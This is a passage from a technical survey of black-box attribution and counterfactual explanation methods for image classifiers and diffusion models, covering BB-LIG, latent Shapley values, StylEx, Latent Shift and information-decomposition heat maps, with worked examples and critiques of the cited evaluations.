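3. Query $f$ on the decoded image and measure its LPIPS distance from the source.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and train the proxy to predict both numbers from the altered code.

The proxy has five linear layers and sigmoid activations. Its two outputs, $p^f$ and $p^s$, approximate the classifier's score and the distance. Backpropagation through the proxy gives the g-direction:

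$$d_g = \nabla_{z_{\text{sem}}}\big(p^f(z_{\text{sem}}) + \lambda\,p^s(z_{\text{sem}})\big)$$

Moving the code against $d_g$ should reduce the loss. The calculation differentiates the proxy but not $f$ or the decoder.

Sobieski and Biecek draw the random vectors uniformly from a ball, and a radius of 4 worked best. In 512 dimensions, more than 99% of a ball's volume lies within 1% of its surface, so nearly all the training codes are at a distance of about 4 from the source code. The proxy's gradient at the source therefore depends more on the trend across the whole ball than on the slope at its centre. This may suit a search for counterfactuals, which also lie some distance from the original.

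A single g-direction gives only one counterfactual per photograph. To get others, Sobieski and Biecek compute the eigenvectors of the proxy's Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. The eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues, called h-directions, are the directions in which the loss curves most. They are at right angles to each other, so they tend to alter different attributes.

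To choose how far to move along a direction, the user scales it to length 1, decodes images at 128 evenly spaced distances from 0 to 3, queries $f$ on each, and keeps the image with the lowest loss. Sobieski and Biecek set the weight $\lambda$ to 1 because at 2 or 4 the search stayed so close to the original that the decision did not flip.

### One direction for a whole dataset

A direction found from one photograph also works on others, so the paper calls these directions global. Sobieski and Biecek tested this on two sets of celebrity portraits, CelebA (128 by 128 pixels) and CelebA-HQ (256 by 256), and on the chest X-rays of CheXpert. The main measure is the flip rate, the percentage of images whose predicted class changes. For portraits, they compared one g-direction with published results for five other methods, two of which, TiME and ACE, appear in the table below. *Text-to-Image Models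 for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2024) presents TiME, which is also a black-box method and steers the image generator Stable Diffusion with learned text embeddings. ACE is a white-box method that combines a diffusion model with adversarial attacks.

| Dataset and class | g-direction | TiME | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ, age | 96.0 | 89.9 | 95.0 |
| CelebA-HQ, smile | 97.5 | 97.1 | 95.0 |
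| CelebA, age | 96.0 | not tested | 96.2 |
| CelebA, smile | 97.2 | not tested | 97.6 |

On CheXpert, the g-direction's flip rate was about 90% for pleural effusion, lung opacity and support devices, 78.3% for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and 74.7% for lung lesions. The best h-direction had a higher flip rate for atelectasis (99.2%) but a lower one for lung lesions (55.2%).

A high flip rate does not guarantee a meaningful edit. Sobieski and Biecek also used an autoencoder trained only on CelebA portraits to edit ImageNet photographs, and the classifier labelled 88% of the edited banjos as acoustic guitars. Such an autoencoder is unlikely to have learned how the two instruments differ, so some of these flips may come from distortions.

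The COUT measure is more informative for attribution. It tracks the classifier's scores for both classes as the original turns into the counterfactual, and higher values mean that the changed pixels affect the decision more directly. On CelebA-HQ, the g-direction scored 0.295 for age and 0.508 for smile, compared with 0.312 and 0.630 for TiME. The g-direction's counterfactuals may therefore include more changes that hardly affect the classifier. BB-LIG is meant to separate these from the changes that do.

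The choice of source image also affects the edit. Across five source images, the flip rate for age on CelebA-HQ averaged 96.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8, but the directions changed the same person's skin, eyes and chin in visibly different ways. Two users who start from different source images would follow different paths, so they could get different maps for the same photograph and classifier. Sobieski and Biecek do not measure how much the maps vary.

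### From the counterfactual to pixel scores

The image with the lowest loss has usually crossed the decision boundary, but the classifier may still give the original class some probability. To get a baseline $x'$, the user continues in the same direction until this probability is close to zero. The images decoded along the way form the path $x_0, \dots, x_m$ from the photograph to the baseline.

The original Latent Integrated Gradients would average the gradients of $f$ over these images and multiply each average by the pixel's total change. BB-LIG keeps this form but replaces each derivative with a ratio:

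$$\text{BB-LIG}_i = \frac{x_i - x'_i}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{f(x_k) - f(x_{k-1})}{x_{k,i} - x_{k-1,i}}$$

If a pixel does not change during a step, the method sets its ratio for that step to zero.

A poster for *Global Counterfactual Directions* calls this a "simple finite-difference approximation of the classifier's gradient". But a finite difference estimates a partial derivative only if the other features stay fixed. Here thousands of pixels change together, so the numerator of each pixel's ratio is their combined effect.

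### Why the scores are not complete

Sobieski and Biecek do not claim completeness, and a straight path shows how far the scores can be from it. If every pixel moves from its original to its final value in equal steps, each denominator is $(x'_i - x_i)/m$. The pixel's total change then cancels, leaving

$$\text{BB-LIG}_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Every pixel that changes at all gets the whole change in output as its score. In a greyscale X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, if the output falls by 0.9, the scores could add up to about 45,000.

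This result also explains why Sobieski and Biecek got what they call a "meaningless attribution map" when they applied the same ratio to the straight path from a black image. On that path, the formula assigns the same score to every pixel that is not black, regardless of the classifier. They concluded that standard IG does not convert easily to black-box access, but the problem is the ratio rather than IG, since GEEX uses a straight path with properly estimated gradients.

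On a curved path the scores do vary, but they do not become correct. On the parabola $(z, z^2)$ from the earlier example, the output of both $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^3$ changes at the rate $3z^2$, and the features change at the rates 1 and $2z$. With many small steps, the scores approach

$$\int_0^1 \frac{3z^2}{1}\,dz = 1, \qquad \int_0^1 \frac{3z^2}{2z}\,dz = \tfrac34$$

BB-LIG gives the models $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^3$ the same scores, $(1, \tfrac34)$. These add up to 1.75, although each model's output rises by only 1. The exact scores are $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$ for $x_1x_2$ and $(1, 0)$ for $x_1^3$.

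The ratio can even favour the wrong pixels. Suppose a path has two steps, and the output falls by 0.8 in the first and stays constant in the second. A pixel in the fireboat's jets darkens by 0.4 and then by 0.1. A pixel in the harbour darkens by 0.1 and then by 0.4. The timing suggests that the jets matter more, but the scores are

$$\frac{0.5}{2}\cdot\frac{0.8}{0.4} = 0.5 \quad \text{(jets)}, \qquad \frac{0.5}{2}\cdot\frac{0.8}{0.1} = 2 \quad \text{(harbour)}$$

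The harbour pixel scores four times as high because it barely changed when the output fell. If it had not changed at all in that step, the zero rule would have set its score to 0. A tiny change in one pixel can therefore raise its score from 0 to the highest on the map.

The method also has trouble with negative contributions. If the output falls throughout and a pixel moves in only one direction, the pixel's score is always positive, even if its change pushed the output up.

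### How Sobieski and Biecek evaluated the maps

The paper's main example is a smiling face and its counterfactual. The absolute difference between the two images shows changes to the mouth, nose, eyes and a hair clip. The BB-LIG map emphasises the teeth and the tip of the nose and is almost blank elsewhere. This looks plausible for a smile classifier, but the example does not test whether the classifier used those pixels.

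Sobieski and Biecek also measured how concentrated the maps are, using 128 images for each class and comparing BB-LIG only with the absolute difference. For lung lesions, BB-LIG had a sparseness of 0.757, compared with 0.533 for the absolute difference. Its entropy was 9.67, compared with 10.34, which corresponds to an even spread over about 16,000 pixels instead of 31,000. The results for atelectasis were similar, with a sparseness of 0.852 compared with 0.560.

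None of the measures behind these results involves the classifier, and a map with a single random bright pixel would do better on all of them. The ratio also tends to produce a few very large scores, which make a map more concentrated whether or not those scores are correct. Sobieski and Biecek nevertheless take the results as strong evidence that BB-LIG picks out the changes that influence the classifier.

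The paper does not compare BB-LIG with maps made from true gradients. Its classifiers are ordinary DenseNets, so one could have backpropagated through them at every image on the same path. That comparison would have shown directly how much the ratio distorts the scores.

It is also unclear whether the method sums the ratios over all steps. The formula does, but the published pseudocode overwrites the stored ratio at each step, so only the last one counts. This may be an error in the printed pseudocode, but Sobieski and Biecek report that BB-LIG maps have far fewer non-zero pixels than the absolute difference, which is hard to explain with the formula. A pixel that differs between photograph and baseline must change in at least one step, so its summed score will rarely be exactly zero. Using only the last step would produce many more zeros, as would rounding small scores.

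### The cost in queries

Training the proxy takes the most queries, but the user trains it only once per classifier and class. Sobieski and Biecek tried training on between 1,024 and 28,672 decoded images, each of which takes one query. The loss of the best counterfactual stopped improving at about 8,000 images for most values of $\lambda$, and was already close to that level at 1,024. Searching along the direction then takes 128 queries for each new photograph.

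With 8,192 training images and 128 photographs to explain, the total is 24,576 queries, or 192 per photograph. FreeMCG uses about 700 per photograph and GEEX 5,000. BB-LIG can reuse the outputs from the search if the baseline falls within the search's range. Otherwise it needs more queries, and the paper does not state how many steps the attribution path has.

The decoder takes more compute to run. Each image takes 250 passes through the denoising network, so the proxy's training set alone requires about two million passes.

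The same queries could support a better estimate. The proxy's score output has a gradient with respect to the semantic code, and the projection from the previous section would convert it into pixel gradients along the decoder's surface. Multiplying these gradients by the pixel changes at each step would give scores that approximately add up to the change in output. The projection needs no further queries, but estimating the decoder's derivatives takes about 512 extra decoded images at each path point. The proxy is accurate only near its source image, so each new photograph would probably need its own proxy. Sobieski and Biecek do not test this variant, which would still miss the part of the gradient perpendicular to the surface.

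### Later work on counterfactuals

Later papers find counterfactuals in other ways. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) also edits the semantic code of a diffusion autoencoder, but uses gradients of the explained model to choose the edit. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) needs only black-box access and doesn't train a proxy. It uses a pre-trained image editor to make one conceptual edit at a time.

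*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) compares four methods, though not the one by Sobieski and Biecek. On some datasets, ACE and two related white-box methods tended to change secondary features that cover few pixels. Such a counterfactual would be a poor baseline for BB-LIG, because the main features would not change along the path and would score zero.

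## Scoring latent factors instead of pixels

Scoring latent factors instead of pixels avoids the problem of splitting credit among pixels. The factors may be the generator's own coordinates or named attributes, such as a person's age or hair colour. The user can set each factor separately to its value in the input or the baseline, decode the result and query $f$, all without gradients of $f$. But the scores no longer show which parts of the image influenced the classifier.

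### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its members. Here the members are $n$ latent factors. For any set $S$ of factors, let $v(S)$ be the output of $f$ on the image decoded with the factors in $S$ at their input values and the rest at their baseline values. The score of factor $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

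$N$ is the set of all factors. The bracketed term is the change in output when factor $j$ switches to its input value, and the weights average this change over every order in which the factors could switch.

Suppose a generator has one factor for the fireboat's jets and one for the harbour behind it. Four queries cover all the combinations:

| Jets | Harbour | Output for "fireboat" |
|---|---|---|
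| Baseline | Baseline | 0.1 |
| Input | Baseline | 0.5 |
| Baseline | Input | 0.2 |
| Input | Input | 0.9 |

The jets raise the output by 0.4 if they switch first and by 0.7 if they switch after the harbour, so their score is the average, 0.55. The harbour adds 0.1 if it switches first and 0.4 if it switches after the jets, so it scores 0.25. The scores add up to 0.8, the full change in output.

The number of combinations doubles with each factor. Ten factors take 1,024 queries, and 20 take more than a million. With more factors, the user can sample random orders instead, and 100 orders of 512 coordinates take about 51,000 queries.

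### Switching one at a time or moving all together

Each order of switching is a path from baseline to input that changes one factor at a time, so the whole change in output at each step is attributed to the factor that changed. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) treats the Shapley value as an average over many paths. IG applied to the latent factors would change them all together along one straight line, and would need the derivative of the output with respect to each factor.

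IG and Shapley values agree whenever the output changes linearly with each factor while the others stay fixed. The simplest function that fits the table, $0.1+0.4a+0.1b+0.3ab$, meets this condition, where $a$ and $b$ run from 0 to 1 as the jets and harbour move from baseline to input. IG therefore also gives scores of 0.55 and 0.25. If the last term is $0.3a^2b$ instead, the four outputs in the table and the Shapley values stay the same, but IG gives 0.60 and 0.20.

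The Shapley value therefore leaves out everything between the two settings of a factor. This can matter for a factor such as age, which has a natural halfway point, but matters less for "wearing glasses", which has none. A user with only black-box access can compute either score, since forward differences over ten factors take only 11 queries at each point of the path.

### Shapley values for semantic factors

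de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*, apply the Shapley value to latent factors with a readable meaning. They don't use one fixed baseline. For each set $S$ they take the remaining factors from other images $x'$ in the dataset and average the outputs:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[f\big(G(z_S(x),\,z_{\bar S}(x'))\big)\Big]$$

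Here $\bar S$ contains the factors outside $S$. The scores add up to the output on the reconstruction of $x$ minus the average output on reconstructions of other images. They don't account for the reconstruction gap, which is any difference between the output on $x$ and the output on its reconstruction.

De Mijolla and colleagues tested the method on dSprites, a set of synthetic images that vary in shape, scale, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. The model they explained used a known rule, sorting images by the number of white pixels in the top half. The method correctly assigned most of the credit to vertical position and scale, and little to the other factors. A pixel map could not have separated scale from shape, because both affect the same pixels. The test was somewhat favourable, however, because they first rotated the VAE's latent space to align its coordinates with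 horizontal and vertical movement, which a user who doesn't already know the true factors couldn't do.

A classifier of "attractiveness" in celebrity photographs was explained using STGAN, a network that edits labelled attributes of a face. Gender had the largest influence, followed by factors such as age, glasses and blond hair. An extra "unlabelled" factor collected everything the labels did not cover. As a check, the same method was applied to a classifier trained to detect a slightly open mouth, and most of the credit went to that attribute.

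In one portrait, a change to the "young" attribute was barely visible but had a large effect on the classifier's output. De Mijolla and colleagues queried the classifier on a series of edits and concluded that it does use this feature. But the edits came from STGAN, the same network used for the explanation, so the classifier may have responded to some other faint change that STGAN makes along with age.

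Averaging over baselines takes many queries because each score used 5,000 to 10,000 random samples, and each sample compares two outputs. Computing exact Shapley values for ten factors with a single baseline would take far fewer queries, but the values would depend on that baseline.

### Latent SHAP: attributes without a generator

Often a user has a network that recognises attributes in a photograph but no generator that can change them. *Latent SHAP* (Bitton, Malach and colleagues, 2022) addresses this case by extending SHAP, a widely used family of techniques for estimating Shapley values. The method queries $f$ on a collection of images and runs the attribute recogniser on each. It estimates the output for a combination of attributes that no image shows by averaging the recorded outputs, giving more weight to images with similar attributes.

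The method needs no gradients of $f$, but it never measures the effect of changing an attribute. If the classifier responds to lipstick and most people who wear lipstick also wear heavy make-up, the images used to estimate the effect of make-up will mostly show lipstick too. The method may then attribute lipstick's effect to make-up. The queries are also unrealistic, because the method builds them by replacing some pixels in one photograph with pixels from another.

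Bitton and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic problem with eight features, for which they could calculate the correct scores. With 200 background examples, the average cosine similarity between estimated and correct scores was 0.93. Small amounts of noise in the attributes lowered it to between 0.78 and 0.9.

The printed formula measures similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 and turns it into weights with a softmax, so the most similar image can get at most 2.7 times the weight of the least similar. This pulls every estimate towards the overall average and makes the scores too small. Cosine similarity may hide this problem because it ignores the overall size of the scores.

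The celebrity portraits had no correct scores to compare with, so Bitton and colleagues showed that their scores broadly matched the correlations between each attribute and the "attractive" label in the data. A method that picks up correlations would pass this check even if the classifier used only some of the attributes.

### StylEx: searching style coordinates

*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduces StylEx, which looks for coordinates of a generator that affect a particular classifier's output. The generator is StyleGAN2, a GAN that uses a list of style coordinates to control the image's appearance. Changing one coordinate might open a cat's mouth or enlarge its pupils.

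The search itself, called AttFind, needs only outputs:

1. Take a set of images that the classifier does not assign to the target class.
2. Change one style coordinate of one image, decode the result and record the change in the target class's logit. Repeat for both directions, every coordinate and every image.
3. Average the changes over the images. Discard any coordinate that raises the logit in both directions, and select the one with the largest average effect.
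4. Remove the images on which the selected coordinate had a large effect, and select again from the rest.

With 100 images and 1,000 coordinates, this takes about 200,000 queries.

Training the generator does require the classifier's gradients. The generator receives the classifier's output as an extra input, and its training objective penalises differences between the classifier's outputs on an image and on its reconstruction. A user without access to those gradients could run AttFind on an ordinary StyleGAN2, but the generator might not reproduce the details the classifier relies on. For example, a generator trained only to produce realistic retinal photographs may leave out the signs of a disease.

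O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, also train a generative model so that its latent factors influence the classifier. Their method requires a differentiable classifier, despite the term "black-box" in the title.

To explain a single image, StylEx can rank coordinates by the effect of changing each one alone. These effects need not sum to the effect of changing the coordinates together. In the fireboat example, returning only the jets to baseline lowers the output by 0.7 and returning only the harbour lowers it by 0.4, a total of 1.1, but returning both lowers it by only 0.8. If either feature alone were enough for a high score, changing just one would have no effect, and both would appear irrelevant. The Shapley value would divide the credit equally between them.

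StylEx can also use a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the most influential remaining coordinate until the classifier changes its decision. After the first step, the search accounts for combined effects, but it produces a set of changes without dividing credit among them.

### Latent Shift: from latent movement to a pixel map

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, explain chest X-ray classifiers by moving an image's latent code in the direction that changes the prediction fastest:

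$$z_\lambda = z+\lambda\,\frac{\partial f(G(z))}{\partial z},\qquad x_\lambda=G(z_\lambda)$$

Decoding codes for a range of $\lambda$ gives a short animation in which, for example, an enlarged heart shrinks. To produce a pixel map, they take each pixel's largest absolute difference from the reconstruction $x_0$:

$$m_i=\max_\lambda\,\big|x_{\lambda,i}-x_{0,i}\big|$$

Only the direction requires the gradient of $f$. This gradient is with respect to the latent code, so a user can estimate it by querying $f$ on images decoded from slightly changed codes. Cohen and colleagues' latent code has 4,608 numbers, so forward differences would take 4,609 queries per X-ray. They trained the autoencoder separately from the classifiers, so a black-box user could train the same one.

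The pixel map itself contains no outputs of $f$. It shows where the decoder changed the image, but its values are unsigned and do not satisfy completeness. A pixel that changes only because the decoder links it to the heart gets as much credit as one the classifier uses.

Cohen and colleagues measured how much the maps overlapped with regions that experts had marked. Latent Shift's maps overlapped more than IG's in 12 of 14 combinations of classifier and condition, but more than the plain gradient's in only seven. The differences were small compared with the variation between images. A larger latent code increased the overlap but made the animations less convincing, so Cohen and colleagues question whether overlap is a good measure of an explanation.

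Two radiologists also judged 240 predictions, half of them false positives. For correct predictions, Latent Shift raised the radiologists' confidence by 0.15 points on a five-point scale, compared with gradient-based maps. For false positives, confidence should have fallen, but it rose by 0.04 points, which was not statistically significant. The radiologists found the animations more intuitive, but there was no sign that the animations helped them catch the classifier's mistakes.

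### Counterfactual Attacks: from latent movement to attribute scores

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, recalculate the latent gradient after every step and continue until the classifier's output reaches a target. They call the procedure Counterfactual Attacks. It gives a counterfactual $x'$, which they describe with attribute scores:

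$$\phi_a=\frac{g_a(x')-g_a(x)}{\mathrm{range}_a}$$

Each attribute $a$, such as "wears lipstick", has its own predictor $g_a$, and the denominator is the range of values the attribute can take. Goldwasser and Hooker trained the predictors with little compute by fitting logistic regressions to the latent codes of 10,000 portraits.

The search for the counterfactual uses the gradient of $f$, but computing the scores does not require $f$. A user could therefore compute them for a counterfactual from a black-box method, such as Sobieski and Biecek's g-direction.

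Like the Latent Shift map, however, the scores measure how the image changed, not how much each change affected the classifier. If the search removes both lipstick and earrings, both get large scores even if the classifier ignores earrings. Switching each attribute separately and querying $f$ would show how much each one affects the output, but this requires a generator that can change one without the other.

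Goldwasser and Hooker show two ways the method fails. Some portraits had poor reconstructions, so the search started from a visibly different face. In another case, the counterfactual for a gender classifier had much shorter hair, but the scores did not show this because hair length was not among the attributes. "Wavy hair", the nearest available label, ranked among the top attributes for this classifier.

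### Entangled factors

Latent factors are entangled when changing one alters several properties of the image. Suppose a classifier responds only to grey hair, and the generator has a coordinate that a user has labelled "age". Moving this coordinate from baseline to input adds wrinkles and produces half the greying, while a "hair colour" coordinate produces the other half. If the output rises in proportion to the greying, each coordinate gets half the credit. The scores are correct for the coordinates, but a user would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on signs of age other than hair.

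de Mijolla and colleagues found a mild case in handwritten digits, where the explained model checked whether a digit contained a closed hole. One coordinate changed both the thickness of the strokes and the size of the hole, and another mixed sevens with nines. They describe the resulting error in the scores as small, but do not measure it.

A generator can produce realistic images and still have entangled latent factors. If the codes follow a standard Gaussian distribution, rotating the latent space leaves that distribution unchanged. A second generator that rotates the code before applying $G$ therefore produces the same distribution of images, but its coordinates are mixtures of the original ones. After a 45-degree rotation, credit that went entirely to one factor may be split equally between two.

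The scores mean what their labels suggest only if each factor changes one property and nothing else that $f$ can detect, including changes too faint for a person to see. This must hold in every image and for all settings of the other factors, since the Shapley value switches factors in every order. The factors must also cover everything the classifier uses, or missing properties such as hair length will go unscored. Combinations of input and baseline values must also produce realistic images. This may fail even with perfectly separate factors, because some combinations, such as a young child with a full beard, hardly ever occur in the data.

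### A test on sparse-autoencoder features

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compares SHAP with IG on internal features of the language model GPT-2 Small. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the model's internal activations as a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time. Because these features don't come from a generator's latent code, the test bears only indirectly on the methods above.

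They trained small classifiers (probes) to predict from these features whether a sentence in a film review was positive, then scored each feature by its contribution to the probe's output. To measure actual effects, they changed individual features inside GPT-2 and recorded how much its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. Because the scores explained the probe but the effects were measured in GPT-2, a weak match between scores and effects could be due to differences between the probe and GPT-2.

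For a linear probe, SHAP and IG are mathematically identical. For a probe with one hidden layer and 116 input features, their rankings correlated only moderately (0.62). Yet they predicted the size of the measured effects almost equally well (correlations of 0.279 for SHAP and 0.278 for IG). Neither reliably predicted whether an effect was positive or negative.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to produce a known change in sentiment, either by deleting the only emotional word or by adding a short clause such as "it was wonderful". They then tested whether the scores identified the features that had changed, using AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect identification. SHAP scores calculated for each sentence reached 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions. For scores averaged over many sentences, SHAP and IG share a single set of results, 0.792 for insertions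 and 0.509 for deletions, so this part of the test can't show which method is better.

Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each too slightly to detect. The position of the edit may also matter, because the probes use activations only from the end of the sentence, where the inserted clause is, whereas a deleted word could have been anywhere.

Xie and Al-Moubayed calculated the SHAP scores from the probes' weights rather than by querying the probes, so the test does not show how well SHAP would work with black-box access.

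## Explaining a generative model's own output

A user of a text-to-image model may want to know which word of the prompt accounts for which part of an image. In *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023) answer this for diffusion models by measuring how much a word helps the model remove noise from each part of the image. Their method needs no gradients. Because a diffusion model makes a separate prediction for every pixel, the method also avoids splitting one change in output among many pixels.

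### From denoising errors to information

To score one word of a caption for one image $x$, the user takes four steps:

1. Mix the image with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$: $x_\alpha = \sqrt{\sigma(\alpha)}\,x + \sqrt{\sigma(-\alpha)}\,\varepsilon$, where $\sigma(\alpha) = 1/(1+e^{-\alpha})$. The number $\alpha$ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, so a low $\alpha$ means mostly noise and a high $\alpha$ means mostly image.
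2. Run the denoising network on $x_\alpha$ with the full caption. It predicts the noise on every pixel. Call the prediction $\hat\varepsilon^{+}$.
3. Run the network on the same $x_\alpha$ with the word left out of the caption. Call this prediction $\hat\varepsilon^{-}$.
4. Repeat at many noise levels, compare the two predictions at each pixel, and integrate over $\alpha$.

Kong and colleagues give two ways to compare the predictions. For pixel $j$, the standard estimate is the reduction in squared error:

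$$i^{s}_j = \frac12\int \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\varepsilon_j-\hat\varepsilon^{-}_j\big)^2-\big(\varepsilon_j-\hat\varepsilon^{+}_j\big)^2\Big]\,d\alpha$$

The other estimate ignores the true noise and uses only the difference between the predictions:

$$i^{o}_j = \frac12\int \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat\varepsilon^{-}_j-\hat\varepsilon^{+}_j\big)^2\Big]\,d\alpha$$

It is called the orthogonal estimate, after the principle used to derive it.

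The integrals measure information because of an exact link between denoising and probability. If the network is the best possible denoiser, then

$$-\log p(x) = \frac12\int \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon\big\|^2\,d\alpha + \text{constant}$$

Kong and colleagues derive this from a 2005 result by Guo, Shamai and Verdú. As the signal-to-noise ratio rises, the noisy copy contains more information about the image, and the rate of increase is half the squared error of the best reconstruction. The same formula holds with a caption. Subtracting one version from the other cancels the constant, and the standard estimate summed over all pixels is therefore

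$$\sum_j i^{s}_j = \log p(x \mid \text{full caption}) - \log p(x \mid \text{caption without the word})$$

This is the conditional mutual information between the word and this particular image, given the rest of the caption. A total of 0.69 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) means that the word doubles the probability of the image.

No gradient is needed to divide the total among pixels. The total is the squared length of a vector, which is the sum of its squared entries over all pixels, so each pixel's share is its own term in that sum.

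The division is natural but not unique. The network uses the whole noisy image to predict the noise on each pixel, so a pixel's score is not the information the word would give about that pixel in isolation.

### One pixel at three noise levels

Suppose the caption is "a fireboat in a harbour", the word is "fireboat", and the pixel lies in the jets of water. The numbers in the table are invented and cover one noise pattern at each of three noise levels.

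| $\alpha$ | True noise | Predicted without the word | Predicted with the word | Reduction in squared error | Squared difference between predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.49 − 0.64 = −0.15 | 0.01 |

The levels are 2 apart, so each represents an interval of width 2, and this width cancels the factor of one half. The standard estimate is 0.03 + 0.32 − 0.15 = 0.20 nats, and the orthogonal estimate is 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.18 nats.

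At the lowest noise level, where the word made the prediction worse, the two estimates have opposite signs. The standard estimate subtracts 0.15, whereas the orthogonal estimate adds 0.01 because it counts any change in the prediction. Their difference follows from expanding the squares:

$$(\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon^{-})^2-(\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon^{+})^2 = (\hat\varepsilon^{-}-\hat\varepsilon^{+})^2 + 2\,(\hat\varepsilon^{-}-\hat\varepsilon^{+})(\hat\varepsilon^{+}-\varepsilon)$$

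For the best possible denoiser, the last term averages to zero over images and noise, by the orthogonality principle. If the remaining error $\hat\varepsilon^{+}-\varepsilon$ were correlated with the difference between the predictions, one could use that correlation to improve $\hat\varepsilon^{+}$, so the denoiser would not be the best possible. The two estimates are therefore equal on average, but not for any single image.

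The orthogonal estimate is less noisy and never negative, which suits a heat map. Kong and colleagues use it for their maps but print totals from the standard estimate beside them, so a total can be negative even though no pixel in the map is. The sign also matters to researchers who train a model to forget a concept by minimising this information. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) warns that the standard estimate has no lower limit, so minimising it may ruin the model unless training stops in time.

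The standard estimate is also a small difference between two large errors. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that most of the information in image diffusion models concerns fine texture, which differs little between classes of image, while the information about an image's label comes mainly from its semantic content. Most of the denoising error therefore has little to do with the caption. Kong and colleagues found that the maps located objects best at the noise levels where the word made the most difference. With less noise the highlighted pixels became sparse, and with much more noise the errors became erratic.

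### What the method assumes and what access it needs

The standard estimate assumes the best possible denoiser, which a trained network only approximates. The network's errors with and without the word enter the estimate with opposite signs, so the estimate may be too high or too low, and Kong and colleagues do not claim a bound in either direction. Later work on matching images to captions, such as *Aligning Text to Image in Diffusion Models is Easier Than You Think* (2025), relies on the same assumption.

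The assumption matters less for explaining the model than for measuring information in the data. Even with a poor denoiser, the orthogonal estimate measures how much the word changes the network's predictions at each pixel, though it can't be read as nats of information about real images.

However, the scores do not quite describe image generators as most people use them. Generators usually use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect by moving the prediction further from its value without a prompt. Kong and colleagues leave guidance out because it adds unwanted content. They also compute the scores by adding fresh noise to finished images, rather than by following the steps that generated them.

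Kong and colleagues suggest that the method may help people who can access a model only through an interface. But the user must submit a noisy image at a chosen noise level and read the predicted noise, whereas a public image generator typically accepts a prompt and returns a finished picture. With Stable Diffusion, the user also needs the encoder, because the model works on a compressed version of the image. Each "pixel" in the calculation is a cell of this compressed image, and the published maps are enlarged to full size.

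Most people who can run the method have the model's weights and could compute gradients too. The method still saves memory, since it needs only forward passes. With 100 noise levels and one noise pattern at each, scoring one word takes 200 passes. These can run in parallel because the noise levels are independent.

### Comparison with attention maps

The usual alternative is DAAM, which builds a heat map for each word from the model's cross-attention. Kong and colleagues compared it with conditional mutual information on 6,927 pairs of photographs and captions covering 79 kinds of object. They turned each heat map into an outline of the named object by applying a threshold, and measured its overlap with the outline drawn by human annotators. The measure, intersection over union, is the shared area divided by the combined area. With 100 noise levels, the averages were:

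| Method | Overlap (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole image marked as the object | 14.9 |
| Conditional mutual information | 33.2 |
| Attention | 34.9 |
| Attention, with the information method's noise levels | 42.7 |

The last row, which Kong and colleagues label "Attention+Information", is an attention map recorded while the network denoises the photograph at the noise levels used by the information method. It does not combine the two maps, so the gain shows a better way to collect attention maps but does not support the information scores.

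Overlap with an object's outline is also an imperfect test of either method. The model can use a vapour trail to recognise that a picture contains an aeroplane, and an animal's face may be more informative than the rest of its body. A faithful map would highlight these areas and get a lower overlap score as a result.

Another test measured how well the total information in a caption distinguishes a true description from one with its parts rearranged, such as "a boy sitting on a chair" and "a chair sitting on a boy". On captions about relations between objects, accuracy was 69.1% with the orthogonal estimate, 51.4% with OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, and 50.0%, the same as random guessing, with an earlier method based on denoising error.

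Accuracy was 84.1% for the relation "wearing" and 78.9% for "sitting on", but 51.2% for "to the left of" and 49.3% for "to the right of". The last two make up about 65% of the examples, so the overall accuracy must be an average over types of relation, not over images.

This pattern may arise because the orthogonal estimate gives higher scores to captions that change the prediction, whether or not they improve it. An odd rearranged caption, such as "a shirt wearing a man", may affect the network less than a natural one. Swapping left and right produces an equally natural caption, and in that case the advantage disappears. The test may therefore partly measure which caption sounds more natural.

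### Testing the scores by editing the prompt

A more direct test is to remove a word and see how the image changes. Kong and colleagues ran a deterministic version of the diffusion process backwards to turn each of 100 real photographs into noise, then ran it forwards with one word missing from the caption. With the full caption, this procedure almost always recovers the original photograph, so any large difference comes from the missing word.

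They then correlated each word's score with the size of the change. Across images, the correlation was 0.34 for conditional mutual information and 0.24 for attention. Across the pixels within each image, the averages were 0.27 and 0.21. Conditional mutual information did better on both, but a correlation of 0.34 explains only about 12% of the variation. With 100 images, its sampling error is about 0.09, so the image-level gap between the methods could be partly chance.

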